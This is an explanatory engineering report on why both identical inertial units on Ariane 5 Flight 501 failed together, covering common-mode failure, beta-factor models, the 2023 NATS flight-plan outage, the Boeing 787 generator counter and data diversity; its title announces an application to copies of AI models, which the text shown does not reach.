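# Ariane 5 Flight 501: why two identical inertial units failed together, and what this implies for using copies of one AI model as a safeguard

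## The rocket, its two inertial units and the purpose of a backup

Ariane 5 was a heavy rocket that the European Space Agency (ESA) developed to carry satellites into orbit. It was Europe's main launcher and flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023, according to ESA's *Ariane 5*. Its first flight, Flight 501, took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units that measured its motion, one of which was there only as a backup. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, both had shut down because of the same numeric overflow. Without guidance, the rocket swerved, broke up and destroyed itself.

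Engineers still study the flight because that backup gave no protection. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a paper on how regulators judge complex machines whose failure can kill, calls duplicating vital parts "the single most important engineering tool" for making such machines reliable.

### The flight and what its loss cost

Ariane 1 to 4 were closely related, whereas ESA developed Ariane 5 essentially from scratch and gave it more than twice the lifting capacity of Ariane 4. But its inertial unit, the device that measures the rocket's orientation and movement, came from Ariane 4. Lions, who chaired the independent Inquiry Board, describes the two designs as practically the same, particularly in their software, in the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Sextant Avionique made the unit, which had already flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to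 Furniss, who covered the inquiry for *Flight International*.

The rocket carried four identical satellites called Cluster, a mission to study interactions between the Sun and the Earth. They were to fly together through the magnetosphere, the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field. When a reading from a single satellite changes, scientists cannot tell whether conditions have changed or the satellite has moved. Readings from four satellites at once would let them tell the difference, as Credland and Schmidt explain in *The Resurrection of the Cluster Scientific Mission* (1997). The test flight was to give Cluster a "free" launch. After the flight failed, ESA later wrote, it seemed to the people involved that ten years of work had come to nothing.

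Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or some $370 million, and a year's delay to the programme. It gives no breakdown, but the sum probably represents the financial impact of the failure up to the end of qualification, the process of proving the rocket fit for service, rather than the price of the rocket and its four satellites. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) gave an official estimate of that impact as 288 million ECU (the European currency unit that preceded the euro), which was nearly the same amount at the exchange rates of the time. ESA expected to cover it with the launcher programme's own funds, contributions from industry and income from a later flight.

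ESA's science committee agreed to replace the satellites and fly a second Cluster mission at an additional cost of 214 million ECU, according to ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997). That would bring the total cost to about 500 million ECU.

### How the rocket steered

An inertial unit works without any outside reference. Its gyroscopes sense rotation and its accelerometers sense changes in speed. A computer inside the unit adds these changes to a known starting position on the launch pad to calculate the rocket's current angles and velocities. If the computer stops, it loses the running total, which matters for any backup. On earlier Arianes, the normal alignment before launch, which sets the starting position, took 45 minutes or more. Lions concluded that restarting a unit in flight was not feasible, because the rocket's attitude (its orientation in space) is too difficult to work out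 again after a shutdown.

The inertial unit sent its data along a databus, a shared cable for digital messages, to the on-board computer, which ran the flight program. The program compared the direction the rocket was pointing with the intended direction. It corrected any difference by using valves and hydraulic actuators to swivel the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the Vulcain main engine. Swivelling a nozzle changes the direction of the thrust, which turns the rocket. The inertial units were the only source of attitude information, so the accuracy of the steering depended on the accuracy of their data.

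Most of this equipment sat in a ring-shaped bay above the main stage, 5.4 metres across and a little over 1.5 metres tall. Everything in the bay had a duplicate, according to ESA's *Vehicle equipment bay*. There were two on-board computers and two inertial units. The inertial units had identical hardware and software. One was active, meaning its data steered the rocket. The other was a hot standby, a backup already running beside the active unit. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched immediately to the standby, provided the standby was working.

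The glossary of the European space standards body, ECSS (2023), distinguishes hot redundancy, in which the spare is powered on, from cold redundancy, in which it stays off until needed. A cold spare has some advantages, since it does not wear in the same way, but it would have been useless as a backup inertial unit because a unit switched on in mid-flight would have no record of where it had started. The standby on Ariane 5 therefore had to run alongside the active unit for the whole flight, using the same program and measuring the same motion.

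If the two units' readings drift apart, nothing in the readings shows which unit is wrong, because two units, unlike three, cannot produce a majority. *A new generation of IRS with innovative architecture based on HRG*, which describes a newer launcher unit, gives this as a drawback of the classic duplicated layout. Ariane 5 relied instead on a faulty unit to report its own failure on the databus.

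The Lions Board and Le Lann disagreed about how much protection this gave. The Board credited the rocket with "considerable redundancy at equipment level". Le Lann objected that two identical units are the weakest redundancy imaginable, and pointed to the US Space Shuttle, which flew with four redundant computers and a fifth as a spare. The Board was considering how many kinds of equipment were duplicated, while Le Lann was considering how many copies there were of each and whether the copies differed. Le Lann's more useful point is that the designers assumed, without stating it, that at most one of the two inertial units would fail on any flight.

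### What a second unit protects against

Redundancy means having more units than a task needs, so that one can fail without loss of the function. Someone with an early train to catch may set two alarm clocks, for example, when one would do. The four Cluster satellites were as alike as the two inertial units, but they were not redundant, because the mission needed all four. After the loss, its scientists insisted that a single replacement could not do the work.

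The traveller with two clocks is usually thinking of a random failure, one that comes from wear, damage or chance and doesn't make the other clock more likely to fail. For example, a battery may die in the night. Nobody can predict which night, but a maker who has sold enough clocks can say how often it happens. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* takes its definition from an international technical report on safety systems. Under that definition, a single failure is unpredictable, but the failure rate may be predictable, and can then be used in calculations. Lions found that the Ariane programme also had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and agreed that a backup is a rational answer to those.

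The calculation also requires the failures to be independent, meaning that the failure of one unit must not change the probability that the other fails. Two clocks with separate batteries come close to this, but if both are plugged into the same socket, a power cut would stop them both.

Suppose that each of two inertial units fails at random on 1 flight in 1,000. In a million flights the active unit will fail on about 1,000. If the standby is independent, it is no more likely to fail on those 1,000 flights than on any others, so it fails on about one of them:

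$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If the two units fail independently, both fail on 1 flight in a million. If the standby instead failed whenever the active unit did, both would fail on 1 flight in 1,000, and the second unit would add weight without making the pair more reliable. The rest of this report discusses that condition of independence, first for rocket parts and computer programs and then for copies of an AI model that check one another's work.

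Much of modern engineering relies on this multiplication because it yields figures that no one could obtain by testing. Downer gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period. Two such parts in parallel have a 0.00000001 probability of both failing, a ten-thousandfold improvement that engineers can claim without further testing. Regulators want figures of that order. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, asks that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use.

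The inertial unit's flight record is far too short to confirm a failure rate of one in a million. A unit that failed on 1 flight in 100 would still have a better than even chance of completing 57 flights without a failure, and even Ariane 5 flew only 117 times in total. The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the units' individual failure rates, which is valid only if the units fail independently. If they do not, a clean flight record gives little warning of it.

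Units do not fail independently when they share a design error, which is a mistake in the specification or design and so is present in every unit that follows it. Suppose the maker of the alarm clock programmed the change to summer time wrongly, so that every clock of that model rings an hour late on that one morning of the year. Each clock is in perfect condition and passes any test on any other day. According to the IADC Lexicon, a systematic failure, unlike a random one, happens with a probability of 1 when certain conditions hold. Software is little affected by wear and, as Lions put it, "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system".

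ECSS distinguishes a fault, which is a state, from a failure, which is an event. A fault can exist for a long time before any failure occurs. The clock has its fault from the day it leaves the factory, but its owner sees the failure only on a particular Sunday in spring.

Lions attributes the loss of Flight 501 to specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software, while Le Lann blames the engineering of the whole system and holds that the programmers did what the specification asked. Who is right makes no difference to the backup, because on either account both units had the flaw.

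If our traveller has bought two clocks of the faulty model, both ring an hour late on the same morning. This is a common-mode failure, in which several redundant units fail in the same way from one shared cause. Definitions vary slightly between industries. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), a nuclear safety definition, requires a single event or cause, as the definition above does, whereas the IADC Lexicon's entry allows different causes so long as the items fail in the same way. The wider term common cause failure covers units that fail from one cause, whether or not they fail in the same way. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective.

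A shared cause can disable every unit even when none has a design error or any other fault. Downer describes a British Airways Boeing 747 whose four engines all stopped within minutes at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. If each engine failed independently on, say, 1 flight in 1,000, the multiplication rule would predict the loss of all four on 1 flight in a trillion. But the aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines, and they restarted only after it had descended below the cloud. Until then, the aviation industry had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

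## How both units came to shut down

In each inertial unit, a program that was useful only on the launch pad kept running after liftoff. It calculated a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity until it was too large for the format in which the program had to store it. Each unit's computer then shut down. The Lions report describes these events in reverse order, starting from the explosion.

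The Board's report counts time from H0, the start of the Vulcain main engine's ignition sequence. On 4 June 1996 this came at 09:33:59 local time, about an hour after the launch window had opened, because poor visibility had held up the countdown. At H0 the rocket was still on the pad. The solid boosters ignited 7.5 seconds later and lifted it off, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), which the agency published two days after the loss. On both clocks, the main events were:

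| Seconds after H0 | Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | | Inertial units enter flight mode, and a 50-second timer for alignment starts |
| 0 | | Main engine ignition sequence begins |
| 7.5 | 0 | Boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 25.7 | 18.2 | Guidance function starts |
| 36.7 | 29.2 | Backup inertial unit stops |
| about 36.75 | about 29.25 | Active inertial unit stops |
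| about 37 to 39 | about 29.5 to 31.5 | Nozzles swing to their limit |
| about 39 | about 31.5 | Rocket breaks up |
| 47 | 39.5 | Timer would have ended alignment |

### From lift-off to break-up

The flight was normal until the units failed. The wind was light, at about 1.5 metres per second, and ESA found that the rocket wobbled very little as it left the pad. At 30 seconds it had reached Mach 0.53, or 53 per cent of the speed of sound, compared with a predicted Mach 0.56. It was also 100 metres lower than planned, but both figures were within specification. The overflow therefore resulted from the flight as planned, not from the rocket flying faster than its designers expected.

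Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed as it climbed, as any rocket must to reach orbit. The alignment function in each inertial unit kept recalculating a value called BH (horizontal bias), which rose through the flight because it depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed.

The program first held BH as a 64-bit floating-point number. This format works like scientific notation: some of the bits store the digits and others store the position of the point, so it can represent enormous numbers as well as fractions. The program then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers in a narrow range. One of the 16 bits indicates the sign. The other 15 can count no higher than

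$$2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$$

Lions gives no value for BH at the moment of failure, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose one calculation produces a BH of 32,750.6. The conversion rounds it to 32,751, which fits. A moment later BH has risen to 32,790.2, which rounds to 32,790, 23 more than the format can hold. In binary, 32,790 is 1000000000010110. This has 16 digits, but a 1 in the first place of a signed integer marks a negative number. A computer that copied those bits would have continued with a BH of −32,746.

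The inertial unit's computer raised an exception, a signal that an instruction has failed to work normally. Lions calls this one an Operand Error. The software, written in the programming language Ada, had no code to handle an exception at this point, and the unit's specification required the processor to stop after any exception.

The backup unit stopped first, 36.7 seconds after H0. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The Lions report does not explain the gap. But each unit had its own sensors, and a tiny difference between their readings would have been enough to push one over the limit first.

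The backup unit failed before the active one, so the on-board computer never switched units, because it had no working unit to switch to. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the press release that presented the Board's findings, obscured this order by calling the two failures simultaneous.

The backup stopped about 50 milliseconds before the active unit. Le Lann mistakenly puts the gap at 72 milliseconds, which Lions gives as the length of a data cycle. Lions places the backup's failure in the cycle before the active unit's, but events in successive cycles can be less than a cycle apart.

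Some accounts also mistake times after H0 for times after lift-off. Le Lann says the rocket broke up 39 seconds after lift-off. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, a summary of the Board's report for mathematicians, reports that it flew normally until about 37 seconds after lift-off. The rocket had been in the air for only about 30 seconds when it lost its guidance.

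At that point the rocket was travelling at Mach 0.7, or 857 kilometres per hour, at a height of 3,500 metres, according to ESA. The active unit had reported its failure by putting a diagnostic message on the databus. The message was a pattern of bits describing the state of the unit's own computer, but the on-board computer processed part of it as flight data. It treated the bits as angles, which wrongly indicated that the rocket was pointing well away from its intended direction, and commanded a large correction. The nozzles of both boosters swung to their limit, and the nozzle of the Vulcain engine followed slightly later.

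The correction turned the rocket sharply. Its angle of attack, the angle between the direction it pointed and the air flowing past it, rose above 20 degrees. The air now pressed hard against the side of a structure meant to meet it nose first, and tore the boosters away from the main stage. Lions puts this at about 39 seconds. The broken booster links triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers had intended, about 4 kilometres up and 1 kilometre from the launch pad.

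The misread message affected how the rocket was lost, but the rocket would probably have been lost anyway. Le Lann argues that the on-board computer should have handled flight data and error messages in separate tasks so that it could not confuse them, but he accepts that this would not have saved Flight 501. The Board also held that the mission was bound to fail once the second unit had stopped.

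### Why alignment was still running

The two main accounts disagree about what BH was for. According to the Board's report (Lions), BH was an internal result of the alignment function that indicated how precise the alignment was over time, and the calculation that stopped both units had no use in flight. Le Lann instead describes BH as a value that the inertial units sent to the on-board computer and that determined the nozzle commands. If so, the overflow occurred in a number the rocket needed to steer. The Board's account is more reliable because the Board examined the software itself, while Le Lann worked from the Board's report.

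Before launch, alignment uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation, measured by the gyroscopes, to find which way is north. The method works only if the rocket is standing still in a known place. On the pad, any horizontal velocity the unit detects must therefore be an error, which is presumably why BH could serve as a measure of precision. In flight, the alignment function treats the rocket's real movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

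The reason for running alignment after lift-off dates from earlier models of Ariane, more than ten years before Flight 501. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown, and at 5 seconds the rocket began certain operations that would take several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown in the 4 seconds between, they might be able to try again soon, but repeating the normal alignment took so long that a short launch window could close. Engineers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control of the rocket. Such a late hold was unlikely, and the feature proved useful only once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

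The 50 seconds ran from the start of flight mode whether or not the rocket had taken off, so on a normal launch alignment continued for about 40 seconds in the air. The original purpose did not require this, because controllers cannot hold a countdown after lift-off. Lions doubts that alignment should ever run after lift-off, even on a rocket that still needs the feature.

Ariane 5 did not need this feature. Its launch preparation followed a different sequence, and a launch interrupted that late would not have gone ahead that day anyway. The project kept the feature for what Lions calls "commonality reasons", presumably because engineers thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that worked well on Ariane 4.

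That policy makes some sense, since any change to working software may introduce a new error. But working well on one rocket is evidence only that the software suits that rocket. Le Lann asks what use a bug-free program is if it does not do what the new rocket needs. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, compares the case with Henry Petroski's history of nineteenth-century bridge-building. Petroski found that failures often came when engineers extended a design, rather than with its first, cautious version.

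The quick realignment function had already survived one redesign before Ariane 5. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, reported an account of its history by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board. The original inertial unit on Ariane 4 used mechanical gyroscopes, and its realignment function was written in assembler, a low-level language. Engineers later replaced it with a unit that used laser gyroscopes, and rewrote the function in Ada. The Board's best guess was that the calculation that overflowed had made sense only for the mechanical gyroscopes. If that is right, the change of gyroscope had already made the calculation pointless on Ariane 4, and the new countdown made the whole function pointless on Ariane 5. Engineers had changed the gyroscopes to reduce random failures, and the new unit probably was less likely to fail at random, but it kept the calculation that would shut down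 both copies.

Ladkin concludes that the engineers had reused an old requirement rather than old software. This fairly describes the change from mechanical to laser gyroscopes. It fits the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 less well, because the units on the two rockets had practically the same software, and Ladkin's own overview describes the faulty routine as reused from Ariane 4. The engineers seem to have reused first the requirement and later the software.

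O'Halloran thought it was not clear that engineers could have known, at that stage of the Ariane 5 programme, that the rocket would not need quick realignment, since later design decisions may have removed the need. This is a reasonable defence of the people who first copied the requirement across, but it does not explain why nobody reconsidered it in the years that followed.

### Why the conversion had no protection

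A program can protect a conversion by first checking whether the number will fit. If it won't, the program can substitute another value, such as the largest the format allows, and carry on. Each check takes processor time, and the project wanted the inertial unit's computer to use no more than 80 per cent of its capacity. Engineers told the Board that this was why they had not protected every conversion. Le Lann asks how the project arrived at 80 per cent, and supposes the limit was meant to ensure that the computer finished its calculations on time.

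Processor time was limited, so the engineers looked for the conversions that most needed protection. According to Lions, they analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of causing an Operand Error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

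The engineers reached the right answer for Ariane 4, because on that rocket's trajectory BH could not come near the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the engineers had not fully understood what values BH might take if alignment continued after lift-off. BH stayed within range only because of how Ariane 4 flew, since nothing in the inertial unit limited it.

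Early in flight, Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. To take another invented figure, suppose that BH never rose above 8,000, about a quarter of the limit, in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. If BH rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, the same software on Ariane 5 would produce a BH of 40,000 in that time, which is over the limit.

Anyone who read the code while preparing for Ariane 5 would have had trouble seeing why three variables were left unprotected, because the code did not mention the reasons. Partners at several contractual levels had made that decision together, but their reasons were somewhere in the project's large body of documents. The assumption behind the decision was therefore, as Lions puts it, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

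### Why testing did not reveal the fault

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial unit's requirements and specification, a decision Lions considers even more important. Lions gives no reason for it. Engineers test equipment against its specification, so if the specification omits the trajectory, a unit can pass every test without anyone finding out whether it can cope with the flight.

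Engineers rigorously tested the inertial unit under environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5, but they never tested whether it would behave correctly through the rocket's countdown and trajectory.

Engineers could have run such a test on the ground. No laboratory can accelerate an inertial unit as a rocket does, but engineers can mount the unit on a turntable that reproduces the rocket's rotation and feed its computer artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. Lions states that this would have exposed the failure.

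A statement of the unit's limits might also have revealed the problem. The specification did not mention any restrictions that came from how the unit was built. If it had given the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle during alignment, someone could have compared that figure with Ariane 5's trajectory without running a test.

The other main opportunity to find the fault came at the Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers tested the flight control system as a whole. They ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the on-board computer's commands moved the nozzles, the simulated rocket responded, and its new motion determined the data the computer received next. The simulations covered the planned trajectory, flights with degraded performance or unfavourable atmospheric conditions, and recovery from equipment failures. Many of the components in these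 tests were real, but engineers had replaced the two inertial units with software models. They used the real unit only in simpler tests of its electrical connections and its communication over the databus.

The models supplied the data that an inertial unit was meant to produce. According to ESA, the simulations did not take account of the alignment function, so they did not calculate BH, the value that overflowed in flight. An engineer could make one model fail to test whether the on-board computer switched correctly to the other, but this could not show that the software in the real units would stop both of them at almost the same moment.

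The project had originally planned to use real inertial units. It considered two ways of doing so. The more expensive method was to put the unit on a moving table, which would stimulate the gyroscopes, and to replace only the accelerometer signals with artificial ones. The cheaper method used artificial signals for both. Either would have run the unit's complete software. The project chose the cheaper method, but in 1992 it reversed the decision and left the real units out. Lions lists four reasons:

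- The units should count as fully qualified on the strength of the tests at equipment level.
- The precision of the on-board computer's navigation depended critically on the precision of the inertial unit's measurements, and the facility's electronics could not generate test signals that were precise enough.
- Engineers could simulate the failure of a unit with a model but not with real equipment.
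- The inertial unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6 milliseconds, which made the two harder to connect and might reduce precision further.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It argued that a system test should check that the whole system works for its particular application, as well as the connections between its parts. The engineers had assumed that the inertial unit needed no further validation because it had passed qualification tests on its own and had flown on Ariane 4. The Board thought it clearly better to accept less accurate signals and achieve the test's other aims, since analysis and computer simulation could establish guidance precision separately.

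The first of the four reasons looks weakest in hindsight. The programme had four levels of tests, each meant to check what the previous one could not. The engineers who ran the system tests left out the real unit because it had passed its equipment tests, but those tests had never included Ariane 5's trajectory. Each group could reasonably believe that its own work was complete, though neither had tested the unit's software on that trajectory.

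The concerns about precision, though real, had little bearing on this fault. BH overflowed about ten seconds before the timer would have ended alignment, while the rocket was still gaining speed. Even a test signal that understated the horizontal velocity by several per cent would very likely have taken BH past the limit, only a little later. The difficulty of simulating failures with real equipment did not matter here, because the real unit would have produced this failure on its own. Lions concludes that a system test with the real unit "could" have detected the failure, a slightly more cautious conclusion than the one about the missing equipment test.

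Furniss reported a blunter account from John Credland, the Cluster project manager, who said that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. The Board's report mentions no refusal, only the technical arguments. The two accounts may describe the same decision from different positions, but the Board's deserves more weight because the Board had the project's documentation and Credland was responsible for the satellites rather than the rocket.

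Reviews were the last chance to catch the error. The main partners and outside experts examined the design at every level and dealt with thousands of problems. Lions concedes that this type of error is not easy to spot in a review. The Board still counted the reviews as a contributory factor in the failure, because the reviewers had not fully analysed the limitations of the alignment software, had not seen the possible consequences of running it in flight, and had not realised that the tests would not expose the problem.

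ESA later identified an organisational reason for this. The programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item and had not studied its software in the same detail as its hardware. The software appeared only in the functional specification of the equipment as a whole. Most of the people who reviewed the rocket saw the inertial unit as a box that delivered angles and velocities. The programme had a separate level of qualification for software, but it covered only the software in the on-board computer.

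### How the Board established the cause

The first evidence came from telemetry, the data that the rocket had transmitted to the ground until 42 seconds after H0. Engineers at CNES, the French space agency that managed the Ariane 5 programme for ESA, plotted the data. Within two days, ESA announced that the engines had worked properly and that suspicion was falling on the electrical and software system. The telemetry also showed that the backup unit had failed before the active one.

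The rocket could transmit failure details only for the first inertial unit to fail. Some of the evidence about the active unit, which failed second, therefore existed only in the wreckage, which had fallen over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. According to ESA, almost a hundred people searched the area over several weeks, using helicopters and amphibious vehicles. They gave priority to the parts that mattered most to the investigation, including the inertial units and the on-board computers, and they found both inertial units.

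Before shutting down, each unit had to store the circumstances of its failure in memory that keeps its contents without power. Investigators read the memories of the recovered units and determined precisely what the software had been doing when it stopped. The Board also examined the code and found it consistent with the overflow. On 19 July 1996, Lions considered the chain of events "established beyond reasonable doubt".

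The Board considered one other anomaly significant but unrelated to the failure. From 22 seconds after H0, the hydraulic pressure in the actuators that moved the Vulcain engine's nozzle began to vary about ten times a second. A fault in the actuators might have explained why the nozzles swung too far and the rocket was lost, but the nozzles had followed the on-board computer's commands. ESA later attributed the variations to buffeting, an interaction between the air flow and the rear of the rocket, and reported that further tests showed no sign that it would grow out of control.

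ESA summarized the Board's findings as three design faults in the inertial unit's software. A function meant for the launch pad kept running in flight. One of its variables reached a value too large for the variable's format. And the processor shut down when it detected the malfunction.

The most direct confirmation came after the flight, when engineers ran the inertial unit's software on a ground computer and supplied it with Flight 501's actual trajectory. The same chain of events followed, and the software failed as it had in the air. The engineers reproduced the failure without a fault in any of the rocket's hardware. Lions describes the two inertial units as "still healthy" when they switched off.

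## Why identical copies fail together, and when they do not

The two inertial units on Flight 501 stopped together because four things were true:

1. Both units ran the same program.
2. Both received the same input, in the respects that mattered.
3. The program responded to that input in the same way every time.
4. The response took the unit out of service.

If all four conditions hold, an input that stops one unit will also stop the other and any further copies. If any condition is false, the backup may survive despite having the same design error.

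In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a study for designers of military aircraft, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) write that identical copies of software with identical inputs offer no protection against common-mode failure. This is right only if "inputs" covers everything that affects what the program does, including what is already in its memory and the exact timing of events. Copies that receive the same data can still differ in memory and timing, and these differences sometimes prevent one of them from failing.

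### The probability of losing both units

Suppose that each unit fails at random with probability *p* on any flight, and that a flight triggers the shared design error with probability *d*. If the flight triggers the error, both units stop. If it doesn't, the rocket loses both only when both happen to fail at random, which has probability *p*². The probability of losing both is therefore

$$P_{\text{both}} = d + (1-d)p^2$$

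For a single unit with no backup, the corresponding figure is *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*.

As before, let each unit fail at random on 1 flight in 1,000, and suppose now that the design error strikes on 1 flight in 100. One unit then fails on about 1.10 per cent of flights, and a pair on about 1.00 per cent. In a million flights, the expected losses are:

| Number of copies | Losses without a design error | Losses with a design error on 1 flight in 100 |
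|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,990 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

With the design error present, the second unit prevents 989 losses, all of them from random failures. A third unit would prevent one more. An engineer who multiplied the random failure rates and left out the design error would expect the pair to fail once in a million flights. That estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000.

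The second unit helps much more when the design error is rare. If the error occurred on only 1 flight in 100,000, a single unit would fail on about 1,010 flights in a million and a pair on about 11, so the backup would prevent almost 99 per cent of the losses. But adding more copies cannot bring the loss rate below the rate at which the design error occurs.

That rate is hard to know in advance, partly because it depends on more than the program. For the overflow in the inertial unit, it was zero on Ariane 4 and close to 1 on Ariane 5, although the software was practically the same. The unit's 57 successful flights on Ariane 4 were some evidence about its random failures, but engineers could not learn from them how often Ariane 5 would trigger the error.

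### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause that disables its partner too. If a unit's total failure probability is *p*, the shared part is β*p* and the independent part is (1 − β)*p*, so that

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10 per cent, the pair fails on about 1 flight in 10,000. This is a hundred times the failure rate of a fully independent pair, but a tenth of the rate of a single unit. For hardware, engineers commonly assume a β between 1 and 10 per cent, based on service records or an assessment of how well the design separates the units.

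A fraction of this kind suits hardware because the dependence between units can vary in degree. Downer points out that identical parts tend to wear in similar ways, and that parts close together face the same storm, vibration or power drain. Even so, two bearings from the same factory rarely seize in the same second, and a shock that breaks one may not break the other. Engineers can measure what proportion of failures have come in pairs, and reduce it by moving the units apart.

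With identical software and identical input, the design error stops both units whenever it stops one, so β for these failures is 1. In the example above, the overall β for the pair is 91 per cent, since 10,000 of a single unit's 10,990 failures come from the shared error. This figure would be a poor guide to any other rocket, because the overflow accounted for nearly all of β on Ariane 5 but none of it on Ariane 4, which used the same two inertial units.

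The model also makes shared failures proportional to the unit's overall failure rate. If β stays fixed, parts that halve a unit's failures also halve its shared failures. This may be roughly true of bearings, but the change to laser gyroscopes on Ariane 4 did not remove the inertial unit's design error.

Engineers have no agreed way to quantify the software part. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety systems, calls for an analysis of common causes of failure when software elements need to be independent. But the standard also states, as Ashmore and colleagues note, that no algorithm for combining the recommended defences would be correct for every application.

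### The same program

On 28 August 2023, Britain's main air traffic control company, NATS (En Route) Plc (NERL), lost both copies of the system that processes flight plans. The copies had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software on the same hardware, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. NERL and the system's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the secondary system was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and failures in the links to other systems. The separate rooms and power supplies were sensible precautions against such failures.

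At 08:32 NERL's software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. To extract the part of the route in UK airspace, it searched for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave. The European system that distributes flight plans had already added waypoints, which are named positions along the route. NERL's software accepted an exit point only if the waypoint also appeared in the airline's original plan. It found the entry point, then rejected two possible exit points because the European system had added them.

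The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match and produced a route that left UK airspace long before entering it. Because this was impossible, the primary system raised a critical exception and went into maintenance mode, where it could not pass corrupt data to controllers.

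The secondary system took over, received the same plan, ran the same search and stopped for the same reason. Both had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel thought the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

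The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. According to NERL, the failure required two waypoints with the same code, one on each side of UK airspace, with only the earlier one in the airline's plan. The later waypoint also had to lie close to the exit point, and the true exit point had to be missing from the airline's plan. A system that handles hundreds of plans an hour will process 15 million within a few years, so a one-in-15-million failure can occur in that time even though the risk from any single plan is tiny.

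In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NERL discovered that the software had not always been vulnerable. The 2018 version had a separate check that would have detected that the result was invalid, sent the plan to a person and continued with the next one. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021 to support a change in Scottish airspace, and the final version omitted the check. Some of the 15 million plans had presumably gone through the older version. If so, the fact that they caused no failure was little evidence about the newer one.

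A secondary system that still ran the 2018 version would therefore have survived this plan, though it might not have handled the new airspace. Ashmore and colleagues suggest running an older version beside the newest as a cheap way to make two copies differ, unless the newer version fixes a safety problem. Writing separate programs from scratch is more thorough but much more expensive. NERL told the panel that it uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that cost was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere.

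### The same input

Two copies of a program that take their data from different equipment can still fail together if they share the input that triggers the fault. The Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, which serve the generators on its engines. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a directive in the Federal Register (2015) that if all four units had started at the same time, they would all enter this mode together. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight. Boeing had found the fault in laboratory tests.

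The directive does not give the size of the counter. But 248 days is almost exactly the time it takes to count to the limit of a 32-bit signed integer in hundredths of a second:

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 248.6 \text{ days}$$

If that is how the counter worked, the fault closely resembles the one on Ariane 5, where the limit was 2¹⁵ rather than 2³¹.

Differences in temperature, load or wear among the four units had no effect on this failure, because it depended only on how long each unit had been running. Units started a day apart would have overflowed a day apart. Instead of relying on staggered starts, the FAA required operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take an hour's work. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software in all six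 of the aircraft's generator control units.

Each inertial unit on Ariane 5 had its own sensors, and the two sets gave slightly different readings. The difference could not have kept either unit from failing, because both sets were measuring the motion of the same rocket.

Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, proposed making the inputs differ on purpose. Programs that have passed thorough testing often fail only for a few special values, and work correctly for values very close to them. A small change to the input may therefore avoid the fault. Ammann and Knight described two ways to use this:

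- In N-copy programming, several copies of one program run at once on slightly different versions of the data, and a voter compares their results.
- In a retry block, one copy runs and a test checks its result. If the result fails the test, the program runs again on altered data.

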